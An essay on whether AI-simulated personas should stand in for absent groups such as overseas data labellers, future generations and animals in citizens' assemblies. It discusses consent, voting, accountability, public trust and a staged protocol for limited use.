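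The argument also assumes that nobody would speak for labellers without the model, which is rarely true of living people. Organisers can interview a few labellers, ask a union or charity for a witness, or send out a draft rule for comment. The assumption is more realistic when a meeting is tomorrow, or when students are practising deliberation in a class where everyone has a similar background.

Even then, a persona can be worse than silence if it misleads people. Suppose an accurate statement improves the decision by *b* and an inaccurate one worsens it by *h*. A persona that is accurate with probability *q* is better than an empty seat, on average, if *qb* > (1 − *q*)*h*, or

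*q* > *h*/(*b* + *h*).

The harm depends on the kind of statement. If the persona suggests that error checks might take up unpaid time, members can look into it, and a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes. If *h* is a quarter of *b*, the persona only has to be right more than 20% of the time. But if it states that labellers would accept the checks in return for an hourly wage, members can't test this by thinking about it, and they may stop looking for labellers to ask, whereas an empty seat would at least remind them that somebody is missing. If *h* is twice *b*, the persona has to be right more than two thirds of the time.

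### A perfect copy, a boycott and a deciding vote

If a model simulated the overseas labellers perfectly, it would produce what each of them would have said, including the points on which discussion would have changed her mind. The assembly would then adopt the same rule as if they had been there, even though nobody had asked them anything.

Even if the assembly understood a labeller's views, she could still complain that it had left her out. If a polling firm could predict every vote in an election, most people would still want to hold the election, because voting gives a government its authority as well as revealing what voters prefer. In the essay collection *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels similarly argue that getting the outcome we want is different from taking part in achieving it.

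A flawless model could predict whether labellers would agree to let it represent them. If it predicted that they would refuse, organisers would have a strong reason to stop. A prediction that they would agree would still not be consent, and organisers who are sure of the answer risk little by asking. If the labellers then read and endorsed the simulation's statements, their endorsement, not the model's accuracy, would give the assembly some authorisation.

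Suppose the labellers' union turns down its seats because it objects to the assembly's question, and the organisers put a simulated labeller in one of them. The union took a position by refusing, and the persona would hide it. A more accurate persona would not solve the problem, because an accurate simulation of someone boycotting the assembly would also refuse the seat.

A union has no right to stop other people discussing labellers' interests, and the assembly can still discuss error checks. But the organisers shouldn't describe the persona as participation by labellers.

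The problem is clearer when the persona can vote. Suppose an assembly has 99 human members and one persona, and a recommendation needs 80% support. If 79 of the people vote in favour, their support is 79.8%, which is not enough. The persona's vote in favour brings the total to 80 out of 100, and the recommendation passes. If an employer who opposed it asks why the persona voted that way, the organisers can show him a prompt and a transcript, but nobody can answer for the vote.

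Each human member had a claim to a vote, but the persona's vote exists only because the organisers created it. This difference remains even though all 80 votes were necessary and human members can also vote for bad reasons. The persona could already influence the members through its arguments, so its vote made a difference only because those arguments had persuaded too few of them. A vote gives a real minority valuable protection against a majority that won't listen, but a persona has no interests to protect. Its vote on behalf of labellers protects the labellers only if the organisers have correctly guessed what they want.

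That guess can depend on the wording of the prompt. One reasonable prompt might describe a labeller who supports two children and earns a fixed sum per image, and another might describe one who takes pride in careful work and is tired of colleagues who rush. The first persona might oppose the error checks and the second support them. Both women could easily exist, but neither prompt shows how many labellers resemble the woman it describes.

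Organisers face a similar choice when they invite human witnesses, who also disagree. But a witness can say how typical she is, and other labellers can contradict her. With personas, organisers could choose which view the assembly hears without realising it. So they should write several prompts before seeing any answers, and publish all the results. An objection that every prompt produces is probably worth discussing, although it could simply be the model's default. If the positions conflict, the organisers have two arguments but no evidence about what labellers want, and they need to find some labellers.

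### What the critics think a model cannot do

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024; an update of *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*) lists six benefits of democratic procedures. These procedures give citizens equal standing, authorise those who hold power, and let people take part in political life. They also help people with competing interests compromise, give people a chance to change their preferences by dealing with one another, and draw on what many different people know.

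Lazar and Manuali then consider models that stand in for individual voters. They set aside the question of accuracy and accept that a model might represent its owner more faithfully than many politicians do. They think the experiment is worth running, but conclude that "on first principles it seems a bad idea". Someone who leaves politics to a model gets no practice at it. If the model works from a survey she filled in once, it treats her preferences as fixed. Several rounds of questions would help, but her views still wouldn't have changed through talking to someone who disagrees with her. People on the losing side would also have less reason to accept the result, since anyone can check a majority vote but nobody can properly inspect how a model reached its output.

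The objection about losers is the most serious one to a simulated seat, and it applies whenever a persona directly affects the result. The loss of practice is a good reason to recruit labellers, but a weaker reason to prefer an empty seat, which gives them no practice either. In a related point, Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes collecting citizens' preferences from forming citizens. Tocqueville, for example, valued juries partly because they taught jurors to take responsibility. The essay accepts that AI could make it easier to start participating, for instance by turning a planning document into something residents can understand. A model that translated the assembly's briefing could help a labeller take part, which is better than a persona taking her place.

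Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democratic politics lacks ideas, since somebody in a sufficiently open debate will propose most of the options worth considering. If they are right, assemblies wouldn't need personas even to suggest arguments. But an assembly without labellers isn't fully open, and ordinary discussions leave arguments out. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) put people in small groups to discuss AI in health care for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments from 66 experts and three times prompted participants to consider one they had missed.

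When the bot appeared as a moderator, groups raised about 8–13% more distinct arguments than groups without it. That is only one or two extra arguments, and participants may just have taken up the bot's suggestions. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, it had a clear effect in the first experiment but not in the second. The bot had no persona, and its arguments came from people. A moderator with a good list may therefore work at least as well as a simulated member for finding missing arguments.

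Pressly objects that deliberation requires relationships that a program does not have with a person. Two people who deliberate could have been in each other's position, they both have to live under the resulting laws, and neither can delete the other. In the draft, Pressly imagines an ideal machine that deliberates at least as well as a person and is free for everyone to use, and argues that even this machine would not be a partner in deliberation.

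A rule on error checks changes overseas labellers' hours and pay, and they can complain to the people who wrote it, whereas a persona loses nothing whichever way the vote goes. This difference answers a defender who objects that the standard could exclude labellers too, since they don't live under the country's laws either. Nor does a persona let members deliberate with labellers as an interpreter would, as a defender might also claim. An interpreter passes on what somebody has said and takes the answer back, but there are no labellers at the other end of a persona, so the members' answers reach nobody.

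Pressly also worries that people who get used to patient, articulate machines will become less tolerant of each other. After a weekend with a simulated labeller who always answers politely, assembly members might find a real labeller unreasonable because she is angry or hasn't yet decided what she thinks. Pressly considers these effects plausible but unlikely to be catastrophic, and the evidence for them comes mostly from other uses of technology.

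Some critics of simulation are enthusiastic about other uses of AI. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) was written by a team that included researchers from Anthropic and from the organisation that runs Polis, a platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The paper recommends using language models to sort these statements by topic and to draft summaries that people can check. But it rejects using them to replace human deliberators, because that would take away people's chance to build a shared understanding and risk misrepresenting what the public wants.

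Small and colleagues also tested how a model would vote. In 2018, about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, had used Polis to discuss how to improve the area, and had split into two opinion groups. Claude's votes on the residents' statements were closer to those of the more socially progressive group. Claude chose "pass" or "unsure" less often than that group did, although it had no experience of living in Bowling Green. This was a 2023 model without a persona, so other models, or models given a persona, may not show the same political lean. But organisers should be concerned that it so rarely expressed uncertainty compared with the residents, because a model standing in for labellers should often answer that it doesn't know.

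Barry and Gubbels would allow simulated deliberation for research and training but not for public decisions. Barry also worked on the Polis paper, so the two objections are not independent. Barry and Gubbels describe ION, an AI adviser that Romania's prime minister introduced in 2023 to tell the government what citizens thought. Citizens could send it messages, and it also collected people's social media posts. Its speech at the launch included the words "my role is to represent you. Like a mirror." Its website has since gone offline.

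Barry and Gubbels object that people can't review or contest the digital versions of themselves that such systems create. Organisers could partly answer this by asking for consent and letting people correct their personas. But Barry and Gubbels also think democracy should give people power over their own lives and develop their ability to use it. A persona can't do this for labellers, however good its statements are. It could also become the kind of shortcut Lafont criticises, if members feel they have dealt with labellers' objections without persuading any labellers.

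The defenders' best reply is that people already accept unelected advocates. A charity worker may speak for labellers who have never heard of her, and she may be wrong. I think this supports letting an assembly consider a persona's statements, but only on the same terms. The charity worker can explain how she knows what she says, and her reputation will suffer if labellers contradict her. The organisers should likewise show what the persona's statements are based on and take responsibility for those statements.

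### Speaking for future people and animals

Neither future people nor animals can agree to a persona or correct it. This makes it more plausible that simulating them is better than leaving their seat empty. It doesn't support the claim that the simulation inherits anyone's standing as a member, because no future person or animal could have been a member. The realistic alternative is a human guardian, whom they haven't authorised either.

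A guardian for future generations has a conflict of interest, because she benefits if her own generation keeps more for itself. A language model pays no taxes and has no pension, so it has no such financial stake. Neuman hypothesizes that a model might give impartial advice, a "view from everywhere", because its training text contains the arguments of rich and poor, majorities and minorities, and it belongs to none of these groups. Neuman does not claim that a model can speak for a group, and accepts that it may reflect the interests of the institutions that built it. Future people pose a further difficulty, because none of them contributed to the training text.

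Impartiality also leaves open how to weigh different people's welfare. Neuman compares two versions of choosing rules without knowing who you will be. John Harsanyi concluded that you should maximise average welfare, while John Rawls gave priority to the worst off. Suppose one AI policy would leave three equally large groups of future people with welfare of 10, 10 and 1, and another would leave each group with 6. Harsanyi's approach favours the first policy because its average is 7, while Rawls's favours the second because nobody falls below 6. A prompt that only tells a model to speak for future people leaves this choice to the model's training, while a more specific prompt leaves it to whoever writes the prompt.

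A human guardian has to make the same choice, but she can defend it in public, and parliament can replace her if her reasons are poor. This accountability seems more important than the model's lack of a pension. The model could still help her by working out what each principle implies and looking for long-term effects she has missed. She could then decide what to put to the assembly under her own name.

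Animals are different because they already exist, and their behaviour is evidence of what they need. Researchers can give pigs a choice between two kinds of bedding and see which one they use. In an assembly on AI systems that manage farms, a model speaking as a pig would add nothing to this evidence, and it would make a guess about the pig's feelings sound like testimony. Organisers could instead ask the model to list possible effects on pigs, in the third person, and have a vet check the list.

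### How people react to AI in deliberation

An assembly that the public distrusts will find it harder to get its recommendations adopted, although public acceptance can't settle whether a persona has a right to a seat. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment in which Starke and Lünich compared AI and human decision-makers in public administration. People saw AI as less legitimate overall. They accepted it more when it supported human decisions and consistently rejected decisions that AI made alone.

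In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of deliberation tasks such as summarising arguments, checking facts and moderating a discussion. Each person saw six tasks, three to be done by AI and three by humans, and rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

When AI did the task, interest fell by 0.30 points, or about 15% of a standard deviation, and expected quality fell by 0.29 points, or about 22%. Both effects are small, but people who saw more risks in AI reacted more negatively, while those who saw large benefits showed little or no drop. People were also especially doubtful about using AI to summarise and organise arguments, which researchers often consider one of its most promising uses.

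If the invitation letter for an assembly on AI mentions simulated members, people who distrust AI may be more likely to throw it away, which would make the assembly too favourable to the technology it is supposed to judge. Quotas for age and education may not correct this, because attitudes to AI don't follow the usual divisions in political participation. Leaving the simulated members out of the letter would conceal something people care about. Organisers could instead set a quota for opinions of AI, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about the climate.

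People who have used AI in a deliberation are more positive. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports a study by Gelauff and colleagues in which participants rated AI-facilitated discussions as highly as human-facilitated ones on several measures. In another study, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, an AI mediator drafted group statements, and participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience may reduce people's doubts. But most people have no such experience when they decide whether to volunteer, and the participants in these studies had already agreed to take part.

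Vuk and colleagues found that labelling their bot as AI made no significant difference to its effect on the range of arguments, so organisers may lose little by telling participants that it is AI. However, in the second experiment, most groups with the bot rated their discussion as less representative than groups without it did, and ratings in the first experiment tended in the same direction.

None of these experiments tested a simulated member. Researchers could test one by adapting the Irish experiment in which people read about a decision that had gone against them. Some would read that an affected group had no member in the assembly, others that a persona had spoken for it, and others that organisers had interviewed some of its members. Asking people in the simulated group would be just as important, because an arrangement that reassures residents might offend labellers.

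### The labellers' seat, stage by stage

Suppose the assembly on AI at work meets over three weekends, and labellers abroad are still missing from the population register. The organisers want to use a persona without pretending that it is a labeller. The table lists what the persona could do and when the organisers should look for real labellers instead.

| Stage | What the persona could do | When to find real labellers |
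|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Suggest issues that the draft question leaves out | An option on the agenda could change labellers' pay or hours |
| Recruitment check | Suggest who else does similar work and might be missing | The organisers could reach any of these people |
| Briefing | Suggest topics for interviews | No labeller has supplied or checked the section on labelling |
| Questions | Suggest what members might ask a labeller | Members ask what labellers have experienced or would accept |
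| Drafting | Look for side effects in the wording | A statement from the persona leads members to change a rule |
| Vote | Nothing | Support for the rule depends on what labellers want |
| Public review | Predict objections for comparison with real comments | Labellers contradict it, or none reply |

The persona is safest to use before the assembly meets, when the organisers still have time to check its output. At the agenda stage, for example, the output might include a suggestion that the assembly's question cover unpaid time. The organisers can look for evidence in published research, or ask a union, before they fix the wording. They should publish all the suggestions, along with the model, the prompts and the number of runs, so that others can see which suggestions the organisers ignored.

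The recruitment check could be the model's most useful task, because a mistake does little harm. The model might suggest people who transcribe speech, or who review violent images for social media companies. If some suggestions are irrelevant, the organisers lose an afternoon. They should contact the relevant groups early enough to reserve seats or arrange for witnesses to join by video.

The organisers should interview labellers for the briefing and let them correct the text about their work. They should pay the labellers for their time, provide translation, and avoid recruiting only through contractors, who could choose workers unlikely to complain. A labeller who fears for her job should be able to reply without giving her name to the assembly. If the organisers use a persona's statements in the briefing at all, they should label them as simulated and state which parts come from interviews.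 The label should appear beside every statement, because members will forget a warning they saw once on the first morning.

Members will probably want to question the persona. Doing so can help them prepare for a real conversation, and the persona might give a provisional answer while labellers are asleep. But if a member asks whether labellers would accept more checking in exchange for an hourly wage, the facilitator should send the question to labellers. Their answers should replace the persona's before the next session, and the facilitator should tell members about the correction so that they don't keep relying on the old answer.

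During drafting, the members rewrite an error-check rule because of the persona's claim that it would add unpaid work. Since the claim has changed a rule, someone should check whether it's true, and if the organisers can't, members shouldn't treat it as evidence. Suppose the organisers reach 12 labellers before the last weekend. Seven confirm that they would lose money. The other five are already paid by the hour and want the extra checks because these would bring them more work. Instead of limiting the number of checks, the members might then require firms to pay for checking time, which was in neither the original rule nor the persona's comments.

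The persona has no vote, and the 12 labellers have none unless the organisers give them seats. Giving them seats would be reasonable if the rule affects labellers much more than anyone else. If they have no seats, the report should state that members consulted 12 labellers and that no labeller voted. If the members can't agree because they don't know what labellers want, they should postpone that recommendation or leave the point for the government to settle after further consultation.

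Finally, the organisers publish the draft for comment in the labellers' languages. Labellers should be able to reject any statement the persona made in their name and have their reply printed beside it. If they show that the rule rests on a mistake, the government should reopen it. Labellers can't correct a draft they never hear about, so their silence doesn't count as approval. If none reply, the report should record their views as unknown, and the government should set a date to ask them again once the rule is in force and they can describe how it has affected their pay.
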